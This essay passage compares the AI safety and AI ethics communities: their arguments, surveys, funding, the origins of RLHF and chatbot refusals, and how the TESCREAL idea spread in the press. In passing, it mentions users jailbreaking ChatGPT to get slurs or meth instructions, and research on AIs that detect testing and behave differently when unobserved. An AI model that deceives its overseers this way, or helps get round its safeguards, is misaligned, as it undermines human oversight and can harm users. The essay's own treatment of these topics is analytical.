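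Bowman noticed in 2021 that people working on long-term AI risk and people working on language had very little to do with each other, although the risk researchers were increasingly worried about the language researchers' models. Neither camp's view of the other did much to account for how divided the field was in the 2022 survey.

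## Who called AI ethics politics or content policing, and why?

Safety advocates have other complaints about AI ethics that would stand even if Bender had been right about language models. Some call the field partisan, some think it fusses over offensive words, and many think it ignores how much worse extinction would be than any present harm. Much of the argument dates from December 2022, after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November and users soon found that it refused to write slurs or explain how to make drugs. Some blamed left-wing politics, while others blamed "alignment", which alarmed the people who used that word to mean preventing catastrophe.

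### Christiano's fear for a word

Paul Christiano helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method of training a model on people's ratings of its answers, which OpenAI used for ChatGPT. By 2022 he was running a small nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center. In *AI alignment is distinct from its near term applications*, published two weeks after ChatGPT's launch, he defined alignment as the technical problem of building systems that try to do what their designer wants. He cared about it mainly because he put the risk of an irreversible catastrophe, such as human extinction, at around 10–20%. He feared that if companies presented very cautious chatbots as alignment's great success, people annoyed by the chatbots would take the whole problem to be "making AI systems inoffensive" and turn against it.

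Christiano's post doesn't mention AI ethics, though it could easily be read as a sneer at the field. He listed offensive output as an example of misalignment, alongside ChatGPT making up facts, and thought that fixing such faults could help research on worse ones. When a reader complained that alignment had turned into "forcing AI to express the correct politics", he answered that honesty and helpfulness had each mattered more than political correctness in the work on ChatGPT. He also thought people were exaggerating chatbot "censorship". He later wrote that some present-day uses of alignment could plausibly be top priorities for altruists.

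Christiano wanted alignment researchers to stay out of fights over content. If they solved the technical problem, he wrote, developers could choose whether their systems talk about politics or generate sexual content, customers could choose among developers, and legislators could set limits. He wanted to influence only whether anyone should release a system with a significant risk of killing everyone.

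An objection in The Gradient applies to this kind of neutrality. Bostrom had defined alignment much as Christiano did, as making AI serve the aims of the people building it, and the magazine's writer asked who those people are. For now they are private companies, chiefly OpenAI and Anthropic. One of Christiano's readers raised a related worry, that a handful of developers might give all their systems the same ideology. Christiano replied that this would probably be illegal and would make the developers a political target. He added that anyone who fears AI in their opponents' hands should resist its development rather than hope that nobody will be able to control it. His position is consistent, but it leaves others to decide who controls the technology, which is the question AI ethics starts with.

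### Why Yudkowsky gave up on "safety"

David Krueger, a founding research director of Britain's AI Safety Institute, argues in *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one* that people worried about extinction from AI adopted the term "AI safety" around 2015 to make their fear respectable, by grouping it with problems such as self-driving car crashes. He says the term became so broad that they later had to promote "existential safety" for what they had originally meant.

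In *What does it mean for an AGI to be safe?*, Nate Soares of Yudkowsky's institute explained why he preferred the word "alignment". He thought people heard "safe" as "useless but safe", or as never taking any risk. He expected to need another word soon, because "alignment" was "slowly sliding backwards on the semantic treadmill".

Yudkowsky campaigned to replace the term "AI safety" with "AI notkilleveryoneism", which nobody else was likely to want. LessWrong users quoted his reason, which was that "AI safety" had come to mean "short-term publishable, fundable, 'relatable' topics affiliated with academic-left handwringing". This is the plainest statement of the partisan charge by a leading safety advocate. It also accuses researchers of chasing funding, much as ethics scholars do when they talk about billionaire funding. By May 2023 the new term had spread far enough that Worley (2023) used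 it as a title, *AI Notkilleveryoneism*. Worley was pleased that, after the pause letter, people could suddenly speak openly about the danger, but he still felt weird saying that the stakes were higher than "merely killing all humans".

The name never caught on widely, and Yudkowsky's account of what had happened to the word "safety" is doubtful. Other LessWrong users pointed out that people usually call research on discrimination "AI ethics". Krueger thinks safety researchers broadened the meaning of "safety" themselves because it suited them at the time, and that the damage came later, when the Trump administration and technology interests treated it as another word for "wokeness".

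### Alexander and Aaronson on the guardrails

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist whose blog Astral Codex Ten is widely read among rationalists, wrote about ChatGPT's guardrails on 12 December 2022, a day before Christiano's post. Users had already got around them to make the chatbot print racist slurs or instructions for cooking methamphetamine. Without mocking OpenAI for worrying about slurs, Alexander told readers that even if they cared little about racism or meth, they should be alarmed that a leading AI company couldn't control its own product.

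He concluded that those who wanted less racist AI and those who didn't want to be killed by "murderbots" in twenty years "need to get on the same side right ...". Häggström (2024) quotes the passage in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* and agrees with everything except the twenty years, which he thinks is too long.

Aaronson, who had described ethics people as almost all on the left, was meanwhile building a guardrail at OpenAI, a watermark for chatbot text. A chatbot picks each next word partly at random. He designed a way to use a secret key to make those random choices, so that the text would look normal to a reader but OpenAI could later recognise it. He hoped it would expose students who cheated and people who mass-produced propaganda. *Stochastic Parrots* had warned about machine-written term papers the year before, and its authors endorsed watermarks in their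 reply to the pause letter.

### Is the partisan charge any good?

Häggström makes the partisan charge at more length and more politely than Yudkowsky did. He finds that ethics scholars seldom explain why the arguments for existential risk are wrong, and that the explanations he has seen don't withstand scrutiny, so he looks for a psychological cause. He writes that many ethics scholars, including Gebru and Torres, lean towards identity politics, which interprets social problems as conflicts between privileged and marginalised groups. He suggests that someone used to thinking this way may struggle to make sense of a danger that would kill both groups, and so may accept weak evidence against it.

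He rightly calls this the most speculative part of his essay. He repeats a safety researcher's recollection that a small share of AI professionals think it would be fairer if everyone died, which is hearsay and isn't about ethics scholars. He also counts Melanie Mitchell, who called existential risk "just science fiction" in a 2023 debate, as an AI ethicist. She is best known for research on how machines and people form concepts and analogies, so her scepticism is poor evidence about identity politics.

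Even if politics makes some scholars too quick to dismiss the risk of extinction, they could still be right about biased hiring software. At least among researchers, the charge is not a conservative one, since the AE Studio survey found hardly any conservatives working on alignment. Häggström also looks for a psychological obstacle on his own side. He suggests that longtermists have talked so much about people who might live millions of years from now that others may have concluded the danger isn't urgent. He now prefers to say that AI could kill all of us, and the people we love, within years.

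### Hinton's remark and the argument from scale

In May 2023, the day after news broke that Hinton had left Google, a CNN interviewer asked him whether he should have done more to support Gebru and other critics inside the company. Hinton replied that her concerns were less "existentially serious" than his own. He had just presented himself as warning the public about AI, and Gebru, his former colleague, had lost her job over her own warnings.

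Häggström quotes a fuller statement that Hinton gave Rolling Stone that August. Hinton said he believed that machines might replace people as the "apex intelligence", and that this threat was more serious than discriminatory software, "even though bias and discrimination are happening now and need to be confronted urgently". According to Häggström, Gebru and Torres left out those last fourteen words when they quoted the sentence in their TESCREAL paper, a cut he calls malicious. The text can't show whether it was, but the missing words were Hinton's answer to their criticism. He had also had three months of criticism in which to prepare that answer.

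The argument behind Hinton's ranking is a calculation of expected deaths. A 1% chance that AI kills all of the roughly 8 billion people alive would mean 80 million expected deaths, about as many as died in the Second World War. If every catastrophe that Christiano had in mind killed everyone, his 10–20% would mean 800 million to 1.6 billion. No harm that AI has done so far is nearly that large. Unlike Bostrom's calculations about digital people, this one counts only people now alive, so a person can accept it without being a longtermist.

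Many people would survive some of the disasters that safety advocates fear. An AI that took control of the world might have no reason to kill everyone, and several people on LessWrong have asked others to stop saying it would "kill literally everyone" unless they are confident of that. Halving the total to allow for survivors still leaves 40 million.

More importantly, the comparison measures only the size of a problem, and a person deciding what to do also needs to know how much difference they can make. Effective altruists recognise this and also ask whether a problem is tractable and neglected. GiveWell estimates that its recommended charities save a life for roughly $5,000, so $1 billion would save about 200,000 people. To match that, $1 billion of AI safety work would have to lower the chance of extinction by 0.0025 percentage points (200,000 ÷ 8 billion), or one in 40,000. Nobody has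 a way to check whether a given grant has achieved this or has made things worse by speeding up AI.

### What can ethics scholars say to eighty million?

An obvious objection is that the 1% is made up. Christiano gave no argument for his 10–20% figure. When a reader asked for one, he said he was just stating his view and recommended some articles. *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that we should trust a doctor over an eight-year-old to read an MRI scan, but perhaps not to say whether an apocalypse is coming, because expertise counts for little in distant forecasts that depend on several assumptions.

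A 2022 forecasting tournament supports some of this. The Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on shorter-term questions, for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median AI specialist answered 3% and the median superforecaster 0.38%. Months of argument, with prizes for persuading one another, hardly narrowed the gap. Since careful people differed eightfold and couldn't settle it, their estimates reflect their assumptions more than any measurement.

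But the superforecasters' figure still gives an expected 30 million deaths. Someone who declines to name a probability and then spends nothing on the problem has acted as though the probability were close to zero, which is also a guess. A critic who wants to defeat the argument from scale by disputing the probability has to show that it is tiny. Bender and Hanna do believe it is tiny, so their disagreement with Hinton is ultimately about what the machines can do.

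Another reply is that present harms happen to particular people. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 because face-recognition software had wrongly matched him with a shoplifter, and the city paid him $300,000 in 2024. Nobody had to estimate a probability to know that he had been wronged or who owed him a remedy. Expected deaths from a future disaster can't be tied to particular people and may never happen. People who think about justice this way don't accept that a larger number of expected deaths weakens Williams's claim.

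Verity Harding, a former head of policy at DeepMind, writes in *Beware the Squirrel* that a narrow focus on extinction is at best "careless with the lives of people - real people, alive now". To critics who say that extinction and present harms don't compete, she answers that they do, because money for safety and ethics research is limited. But she also points out that AI companies give their ethics and safety teams a fraction of what they give the teams building products. This weakens her argument, because it means both camps are competing with the product teams and could gain more by asking together for a larger share than by fighting over the current one.

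Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher who has worked in both fields, challenges the contrast between present harm and future catastrophe. Safety advocates usually imagine what she calls a decisive catastrophe, in which a very capable system overpowers humanity. She argues that existential risk can also be accumulative. Manipulation, surveillance, lost jobs, cyberattacks and declining trust could weaken societies for years, until they collapse from a shock they would once have survived. If so, some of the harms that ethics scholars study contribute to existential risk.

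Her argument covers some of their subjects much better than others. It is easy to see how mass surveillance or political manipulation could help to wreck a society, but hard to see how a woman's unfairly low credit limit could. The credit limit is wrong because it is unfair, whether or not it contributes to the collapse of civilisation.

### Casper's answer to Christiano

Stephen Casper, then a doctoral student at MIT and also in the safety camp, soon answered Christiano in *Existential AI Safety is NOT separate from near-term applications*, which he called "a reply but not an objection". He agreed that alignment might suffer if people confused it with making chatbots inoffensive. But he thought safety researchers should care about discrimination, unemployment and car crashes for their own sake, as decent people care about health or animal welfare. He also expected work on these problems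 to produce reusable tools and laws. He argued that laws defining the harm a biased system does and giving its victims recourse would help build a legal regime that also hinders dangerous systems.

He also thought AI safety had more critics than it needed, many of whom should have been allies. He blamed some of the bad press on safety people's "active or tacit dismissal" of these critics' work, and thought it "overwhelmingly clear" that this dismissal was hurting alignment's reputation more than cautious chatbots were. He based this on a number of conversations over a few months, which is too little evidence for "overwhelmingly".

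Christiano agreed with most of this but was wary of blurring the subjects together. His research concerned, among other things, an AI that understands when people are testing it and behaves differently when it thinks it is free, which self-driving cars don't do. A reviewer who believed the research was about cars would find it baffling, and one who liked it for that reason would be supporting it because of a misunderstanding, which seemed to Christiano "kind of dishonest".

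Casper couldn't think of a method that would find hidden misalignment but miss ordinary faults. Another commenter offered a lie detector for language models as a counterexample, since it wouldn't help with a self-driving car that performs badly because it can't do better. The counterexample works for cars, but Casper has the stronger case for chatbots. One of his readers pointed out that Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had worked on stopping a language model from describing physical injuries, a problem that academics outside the safety camp had studied for years.

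They also disagreed about law. Christiano expected rules against catastrophe to look extremely different from rules against discrimination. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, partly supports both positions, because it covers hiring software and the most powerful general-purpose models but sets out the duties for each in separate chapters.

In 2026, Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast Doom Debates, introduced Casper as an incoming professor of public policy at Harvard, with a focus on AI safeguards.

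### How many safety advocates think this way?

Some people who replied to Casper were more hostile to AI ethics than anyone quoted so far, apart from Yudkowsky. One said the technologists building AI regarded most people working on near-term problems as "annoying scolds and culture warriors", and advised safety advocates to keep their distance. Another complained of social pressure to take "intellectually weak concerns about 'AI bias'" seriously, and suggested putting less effort into good relations. A third disagreed, saying that distancing yourself from a camp is a political manoeuvre and that researchers should simply say which work they think is good. These are comments under one post, and angry or strategic people are more likely to comment.

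Safety researchers rarely dismiss AI ethics this way in their papers. Ethics scholars wrote most of the few papers that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classed as radical confrontation. Häggström expected to find each camp telling the other to be quiet, but found that such calls came "overwhelmingly from the AI ethics camp". The safety people he talked to hardly ever objected to ethics research itself, but they were frustrated at being told to stop talking about extinction.

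Häggström sympathises with AI safety, and he was counting demands for silence, which a well-funded camp has less need to make. Coefficient Giving's grants for AI safety are far larger than the Ford Foundation's grants to the Algorithmic Justice League, and people with that much funding can dismiss a rival field by ignoring it.

Almost everyone in AI safety ranks extinction above discrimination, since concern about extinction is usually why they joined the field. Open contempt for AI ethics seems to be uncommon, but it is easy to find because Yudkowsky has a large following and forum comments stay online for years. The tacit dismissal Casper described is harder to count and probably more widespread. In a comment on Casper's post, a deep-learning researcher who had come to AI safety through effective altruism described it as a "cliquey and dismissive feeling" that made some people hesitate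 to join the field and others give up on it.

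## Does that picture fit what AI ethics does and where it came from?

People who accuse AI ethics of policing content mostly have chatbots in mind, which the field took up only recently. Three studies have tallied the topics that the field's members write about.

### What the papers are about

Laufer, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Four Years of FAccT*, sorted the conference's first 224 publications, from 2018 to 2021, by topic. Fairness came up in 69% of them, and transparency and accountability in 26% each. Fairness mostly meant differences in outcomes between social groups. The three most used public datasets were tables of facts about people, covering incomes, credit applications and criminal defendants' risk of reoffending. None of them contained text that could offend anyone.

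Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh labelled the ethics papers in their collection by the risks they address and the remedies they propose. Nearly half, 843 of 1,775, dealt with bias in automated decisions. More papers were about the harm that automated moderation and censorship can do (35) than about detecting hate speech (15).

A critic can find a larger share in *Whose Safety?* (Silva 2026), which used a language model to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences. It counted 4,226 ethics papers, 42% of them on fairness and discrimination and 23% on privacy and surveillance. About 16% were on stereotypes and social bias, which includes what models say about people, and another 4% were on misinformation. So about a fifth of these papers deal with content in the broadest sense. Even that overstates the critic's case, because a study can test whether a translation program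 assumes that doctors are men without calling for any word to be banned.

Research on what chatbots should refuse mostly appears under the safety label. Of the 2,182 safety papers in the same count, 422 were on red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults) and 398 on alignment training. Safety abstracts typically describe problems with words such as "harmful", "outputs" and "jailbreak" (a trick for getting round a chatbot's restrictions). This is partly because Silva defined alignment research as safety from the start.

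### Who taught chatbots to refuse?

RLHF, the method behind most refusals, came from people worried about losing control of AI. In 2017 Christiano, Amodei, Legg and three colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Many goals are easy to recognise and hard to write down, and they linked this difficulty to the fears in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. They showed people pairs of clips, a second or two long, of a simulated robot and asked which looked better. A separate network, the reward model, learned to give each clip a score r that predicted the answers:

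P(person prefers clip 1) = e^(r₁) / (e^(r₁) + e^(r₂))

If two clips have equal scores, the person is equally likely to prefer either one, and if one clip leads by two points, the person prefers it about 88% of the time. The robot then practised to earn high scores, and it learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which a person made in less than an hour.

For a chatbot, developers replace the clips with written answers. OpenAI had about 40 contractors write and rank answers to train InstructGPT, ChatGPT's forerunner, and Christiano was also a co-author of the early 2022 paper describing this. Anthropic trained Claude's forerunners in a similar way, having people pick the more helpful answer in some comparisons and the more harmful one in others. Its researchers found that too much training on the harmfulness comparisons made a model evasive. In December 2022 they published *Constitutional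 AI*, in which a model judges answers against written principles. Anthropic's safety researchers chose the principles, several of which were against racist and sexist answers.

The training method doesn't determine what a chatbot refuses, though. Someone has to tell the raters what counts as a bad answer, and companies have reasons to be careful. In 2016 Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day because users had got it to post racist messages. Companies also face legal risk if their chatbots help people with drugs or malware. Technology companies already had "trust and safety" departments, which write and enforce rules about what customers may do. Dave Willner, who was OpenAI's head of trust and safety when ChatGPT came out, had earlier helped write Facebook's content rules. Outsiders can't tell how much each department contributed to what chatbots refuse.

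Ethics scholars had some influence. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper cited *Stochastic Parrots* when describing the faults of language models. DeepMind based its rules for Sparrow, a 2022 chatbot, partly on research into the harms of language models, some of it by its own ethics researchers. So it is fair to say that the field helped decide what a chatbot should avoid. But safety researchers developed the training methods, and companies decided how strictly to use them. The methods also did little about bias, the field's main concern. OpenAI reported that InstructGPT produced about a quarter less toxic text than GPT-3 when told to be respectful, but did no better on tests of bias.

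### What ethics scholars think of the filters

Some of the sharpest criticism of these filters comes from research that Silva classifies as ethics. Maarten Sap and colleagues found in 2019 that software for detecting hate speech was up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. The people who rated the training examples had misjudged the dialect, and the software reproduced their errors. A 2021 paper, *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found that removing toxicity from a language model made it worse at handling both the same dialect and text that mentions minority groups.

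Human feedback may also hide prejudice. In *Nature* in 2024, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues gave language models the same statements in African American English and in standard American English. The models suggested less prestigious jobs for speakers of African American English, and in imagined trials were more likely to convict them and sentence them to death. Human feedback had taught the models to say pleasant things about Black people when asked directly, but making them less offensive in this way had not removed the prejudice against the dialect.

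Building filters also requires people to read the worst material first, as the Kenyan workers did for OpenAI. In October 2022, before ChatGPT existed, Gebru, Adrienne Williams and Milagros Miceli argued in the magazine *Noema* that AI ethics should focus on the exploitation of such workers and support their attempts to organise. The field has mostly not followed that advice. Silva counts 58 papers on labour and data work, 1.4% of the ethics total.

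### Is the field political?

Many leading members of AI ethics say openly that it is. Buolamwini named her organisation the Algorithmic Justice League, and Gebru founded DAIR to do research free of Big Tech's influence. *Whose Safety?* argues for racial justice and says that AI safety has defined catastrophe in a way that leaves out harm to Black people.

Aaronson's remark that ethics people are almost all on the left also holds up fairly well. Laufer and colleagues emailed 918 people who had written, reviewed or organised for FAccT, and 60 replied. Of the 54 who described their politics, 67% chose "liberal" and none chose "conservative" or "libertarian". The most common write-in answer was "socialist". If the 54 were a random sample, it would be unlikely that more than about 6% of the community was conservative or libertarian. They were volunteers, but they would have to be very unrepresentative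 to hide a large conservative wing. All five researchers also placed themselves on the left, and they said the lack of political variety at FAccT was one reason for the study.

Their scholarly reply to the partisan charge is that no technical work is neutral. COMPAS, the software behind one of those three datasets, shows what they mean. It predicts whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica looked at defendants in a Florida county who had not gone on to reoffend. COMPAS had rated 45% of the Black ones as higher risk, but only 23% of the white ones. The company that sold it answered that a high score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending in both groups. Both were right, and the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed why with a short identity:

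false alarm rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m)

Suppose software predicts who will reoffend in two groups. In both groups, 60% of the people it flags reoffend, and it misses 35% of those who reoffend. If half of the first group reoffends, the software wrongly flags 43% of those who don't. If 40% of the second group reoffends, it wrongly flags only 29%. Unless the groups reoffend at the same rate or the predictions are perfect, the software can't be equally reliable for both groups and also make mistakes at the same rates. Somebody has to choose which of these to equalize, and the choice affects who goes to jail.

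The figure for p is not neutral either, because the arrests and convictions that courts know about depend on where the police look, as opponents of such software have long argued.

Value choices also go unstated in ordinary AI research. Abeba Birhane, Pratyusha Kalluri and colleagues read 100 highly cited machine-learning papers for *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022). Most justified the work by its performance, efficiency or novelty. Only 15% connected the work to a need in society, and 1% discussed possible harm.

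These arguments show that engineers can't avoid value judgements, but not that the left's judgements are correct. A conservative judge could accept every step of Chouldechova's reasoning and still prefer a score that is equally reliable for both groups. Saying that "nothing is neutral" can also obscure differences of degree, since a proof is much less political than a campaign.

Much of the field's output looks less like activism than its critics suggest. According to Laufer and colleagues, most of FAccT's papers on accountability proposed auditing tools or industry standards, and the conference had published little on regulation. In Silva's sample of ethics papers, only 5–7% are mainly about race, and fewer than 2% name Black communities.

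### Older than the companies' interest

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT who had fled Nazi Germany as a boy, wrote one of the first chatbots, ELIZA, in the 1960s. It imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements into questions. His secretary had watched him build it, yet she asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that computers should not do some jobs, such as a judge's or a psychotherapist's, even if they can. Many ethics scholars make a similar argument about automated decisions, and Bender's warning about fluent messages is similar to Weizenbaum's worry about ELIZA.

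Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum's 1996 paper *Bias in Computer Systems*, which would fit easily into a FAccT programme today, looked at 17 real systems. One was airline-owned flight-booking software that tended to show some carriers' flights first, which mattered because travel agents usually booked from the first screen. Friedman and Nissenbaum sorted bias by whether it came from society, from technical limits such as screen size, or from people using a system in a setting its designers never imagined. They wanted engineers to judge a system by its freedom from bias as well as by its reliability and efficiency.

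AI ethics also has roots in civil-rights law. In 1988 Britain's Commission for Racial Equality found that St George's, a London medical school, had discriminated by screening applicants with a computer program that marked down women and people with non-European names. The school had designed the program to imitate its staff's past decisions. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which passed with votes from both parties, led psychologists to ask when an employment or school test was unfair. Ben Hutchinson and Margaret Mitchell showed in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (2019) that these psychologists had worked out close equivalents of several definitions of fairness that computer scientists later adopted.

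The idea that machines embody choices about power came from science and technology studies, and the usual reference is Langdon Winner's 1980 essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* Its most famous example, that the planner Robert Moses built low bridges to keep buses carrying poor and Black New Yorkers away from the beach, is now in doubt. The FAccT conference grew out of an annual workshop on fairness in machine learning, where computer scientists and lawyers were meeting by 2014.

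This ancestry includes left-wing thought, especially critical theory. But it also includes a law against discrimination and a complaint about airlines' booking screens, which are hard to describe as left-wing politics in disguise.

### Who pays for AI ethics?

Some of the harshest accounts of the field's origins come from within it, and they contradict the picture of its members as left-wing scolds. In April 2019, Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to ‘delay and avoid’ regulation* reported that the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger had accused companies of "ethics washing", or paying for academic debate to stall real regulation. That December, Rodrigo Ochigame, who had worked for 14 months in an AI ethics group at the MIT Media Lab, went further in The Intercept's *The Invention of “Ethical AI”*, calling AI ethics "a field conjured by a corporate lobby".

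Ochigame's argument depends on distinguishing three kinds of regulation. A government can leave a technology to voluntary principles, require technical adjustments that cost companies little, or restrict and ban it. Companies prefer the first two, and talk of "bias" and "fairness" suits them because it implies that facial recognition needs better data rather than a ban. One of Ochigame's examples is the Partnership on AI, which Microsoft, Google, Facebook, IBM and Amazon founded in 2016. In 2018 its staff drafted a statement on a Californian law that expanded the use of software like COMPAS in decisions about jailing people before trial. Ochigame and three colleagues objected that the draft treated the problem as technical. Joichi Ito, the Media Lab's director, told a financier that the partnership would "water down" what his group said, but the lab did not leave.

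The money was real too. Ito helped to run a $27 million fund for AI ethics at MIT and Harvard, nearly as much as Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI in 2017. Most of it came from Pierre Omidyar of eBay and Reid Hoffman of LinkedIn, and some of it supported the creation of FAccT. (Omidyar also pays for The Intercept.)

"Conjured" is still the wrong word. Ochigame wrote that AI researchers had been largely uninterested in ethics, quoting a joke about ethicists by the MIT pioneer Marvin Minsky. But Weizenbaum, also at MIT, had written a book on the subject. Ochigame also granted that a handful of papers on fair algorithms had appeared earlier and that some of the newer research was useful. The evidence better supports the weaker claim that companies' money helped to favour technical fixes over bans. The absence of discussion of regulation at FAccT fits this claim, although a conference where more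 than 60% of the papers came from science and engineering might have favoured technical fixes anyway.

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) compared technology companies with the tobacco industry, which paid for decades of research to create doubt about whether smoking causes cancer. Abdalla and Abdalla looked up the funding of computer scientists at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. Of the 33 who had published on AI ethics and whose funding they could establish, 19 (58%) had received money directly from a big technology company at some point. When they also counted student grants and past jobs, the total rose to 32.

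The funding figures look less damning for ethics in particular when compared with those for other computer scientists. Among all computer scientists with known funding, 52% had direct company money. Among those working on AI, the paper's figures put it at 48 of 83, or 58%, the same share as among ethics researchers. The test is also broad, since one small award years earlier counts. Abdalla and Abdalla argue that people who depend on a company's money come to see problems its way, whether or not anyone intends it. They do not claim that the companies set out to corrupt anyone.

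Google, Microsoft and Facebook also sponsored FAccT in its early years, Google every year from 2018 to 2020. Several respondents to Laufer and colleagues' survey wanted the conference to be more open about its ties to industry. The conference still suspended Google's sponsorship in 2021, after the company fired Margaret Mitchell. The AI Now Institute took money from Microsoft, Google and DeepMind, but its co-founder Meredith Whittaker helped lead the protests inside Google.

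Gebru tried to avoid the problem when she started DAIR in December 2021. It began with $3.7 million from the Ford, MacArthur and Rockefeller foundations, George Soros's Open Society Foundations, and the Kapor Center. Mitch Kapor, who set up the Kapor Center with his wife, Freada Kapor Klein, made his money from the software company Lotus, so some of DAIR's first funding came from a technology fortune too. The other funders' money came from cars, insurance, oil and finance. In the 1920s and 1930s, the Rockefeller Foundation also paid for research at a German institute devoted to human heredity and eugenics.

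DAIR's page on TESCREAL links to Politico's report on the Future of Life Institute under a heading about a "$665 million TESCREAL donation". That gift was about 180 times DAIR's starting funds. The donors differ in their interests as well as their wealth. Moskovitz and Tallinn hold large stakes in particular AI companies, whereas a foundation with a diversified endowment probably owns some technology shares among many others. DAIR's funders have less to gain from the success of any one AI company, though they are no more answerable to the public than Moskovitz.

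## How did the stories enter journalism, books and scholarship?

The heading on DAIR's page combines two stories that started separately. The eugenics story began as a lecture, then spread through magazines and finally appeared in a journal. The funding story began as a newspaper investigation, and other outlets changed it as they repeated it.

### From a lecture to a journal

On 15 February 2023 Gebru spoke to about 150 people at Stanford. According to The Stanford Daily's *‘Utopia for Whom?’* (2023), she said that AGI "has roots in first wave eugenics" and called transhumanism inherently discriminatory, because it has to define what an enhanced human is like. The talk included much of the argument she later published with Torres, but the student reporter's article doesn't contain the acronym TESCREAL. That year she also gave a lecture called *Eugenics and the Promise of Utopia through AGI*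 at a conference on secure machine learning. *Talk by Dr. Gebru*, a student's blog post, points readers to the recording.

Torres explained the acronym TESCREAL in a Twitter thread in March. Gebru gave the lecture at Middlebury College in Vermont on 24 April, as Ellingwood (2023) noted a few days later in *A Discussion of AI, Eugenics, and Their Risky Futures*. Another student's post, *Introduction to Dr. Timnit Gebru*, describes Gebru explaining the letters and links to a thread by a "co-preeminent expert", presumably Torres. The student understood TESCREAL as a name for the main types of people pushing for AGI, and added that "the specifics of the categories don't matter as much".

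Journalists began using the word "TESCREAL" within days. Business Insider included Gebru and Torres in a profile of Sam Altman on 27 April, Dave Troy explained the word in The Washington Spectator on 1 May, and Anjana Ahuja described the bundle in the Financial Times on 10 May. When Torres wrote about it for Truthdig on 15 June, the paper behind the word was "as-yet unpublished". Marc Andreessen had already called himself a "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile.

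Torres made a stronger claim in that magazine essay than in the later paper with Gebru. "Little that's going on right now with AI makes sense outside the TESCREAL framework," Torres wrote in the essay. In the paper's abstract, Gebru and Torres argue that a framework rooted in eugenics motivates "much of" the drive to build AGI.

In December the novelist Charles Stross used the acronym in a Scientific American essay asking billionaires to stop trying to make the science fiction they grew up on real. The media scholar Ethan Zuckerman discussed it in Prospect in January 2024. First Monday published the paper on 14 April 2024, almost a year after the press began using its central term.

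Until the paper was available, journalists could interview Gebru or Torres, watch the lecture or read Torres's essays, but they could not look up the paper's references. This partly excuses those who repeated the genealogy unchecked, though Huxley's essay and Bostrom's 2002 paper were both easy to find.

### The eugenics drops out

Troy's *Understanding TESCREAL* shows how quickly the story changed. His subject was Silicon Valley's turn to the right, and he wrote only one sentence about eugenics, saying that some people see echoes of it in fears of superintelligence "even as others reject such charges". He focused much more on cosmism, which he took to mean the ideas of Russian thinkers such as Nikolai Fyodorov, who wanted to raise the dead, and Vladimir Vernadsky, who influenced Vladimir Putin's chief of staff. He concluded that the TESCREAL bundle was integral to Eurasianism, the view that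 Russia should lead a bloc opposed to the liberal West.

In a conversation with Gebru hosted by Truthdig, Torres acknowledged the Russian cosmists but said "we're really focused on the modern form" of cosmism, which Goertzel set out. Troy gave little evidence for a Russian connection. He wrote that the rocket pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky had deeply influenced Musk, and asserted, without showing how, that longtermism drew on Russian cosmism. Torres still mentioned Troy's article in June as a sign that the word was catching on.

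Later writers attached the acronym TESCREAL to other histories. The blog Third Bit (2026) first describes George Gilder, a conservative writer who thought the male breadwinner was the natural order and became a favourite speaker at technology conferences. It then calls TESCREAL the ideology that "now dominates the most politically active corner of the tech industry". *The Curious Sci-Fi Beliefs of the AI Tech Elite* (Midlane, 2025), an interview with Torres for the British socialist magazine Tribune, uses TESCREAL to explain the pessimism behind Big Tech.

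In *P(doom)*, an opinion piece in Imperial College London's student newspaper, Mathur (2026) treats the acronym as an established genealogy and describes nearly all of AI's powerful players as "Right-of-Centre Americans". The people he discusses include the Swede Bostrom, the Estonian Tallinn and William MacAskill, the Scottish philosopher who co-founded effective altruism.

By this stage "TESCREAL" often means little more than what rich people in Silicon Valley believe. That looser meaning is more convenient, but nobody can check it against Huxley's papers or the Extropians' mailing list.

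### One Politico article, retold

*How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* came out on 13 October 2023. The left-wing online show The Young Turks (TYT, 2023) covered it in a ten-minute segment the same day. Written versions followed, each blaming a different party.

The conservative Daily Caller News Foundation, whose articles other outlets can reprint free, called Open Philanthropy "left-wing" in the first sentence of its article. Its reporter added that Moskovitz and Tuna give overwhelmingly to Democrats. The article kept Open Philanthropy's statement that it had played no active part in choosing or placing the fellows, and it gave the senators' parties, which showed that some of the offices were Republican. It omitted the word "million" when it described Altman leading a "$50 fundraising effort" for Moskovitz's company.

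Miguel (2023) changed much more in *Big-money AI Tech Network Has Tentacles Throughout Washington*, an article for The New American, the magazine of the far-right John Birch Society. He reported Open Philanthropy's $5.2 million grant to the Center for AI Safety as $5.2 billion, more than a quarter of Moskovitz's fortune.

That was presumably a slip, but Miguel changed Deborah Raji's argument. In Politico, she worried that licences would protect the leading companies. Miguel turned this into an accusation about motive. He has her contend that Open Philanthropy wants licences to protect those companies because they are in its network. He then added a motive of his own, claiming that the foundation was using fear "as justification for imposing more government control".

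Lazzaro got her figures right in Fortune's AI newsletter on 17 October, but she wrote that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence" and described "Silicon Valley forces" trying to sway officials "quietly from the inside". She left out Horizon's name and every reply. She then turned to Big Tech's lobbying, so a reader could easily miss that Open Philanthropy and the companies mostly wanted opposite things from Congress.

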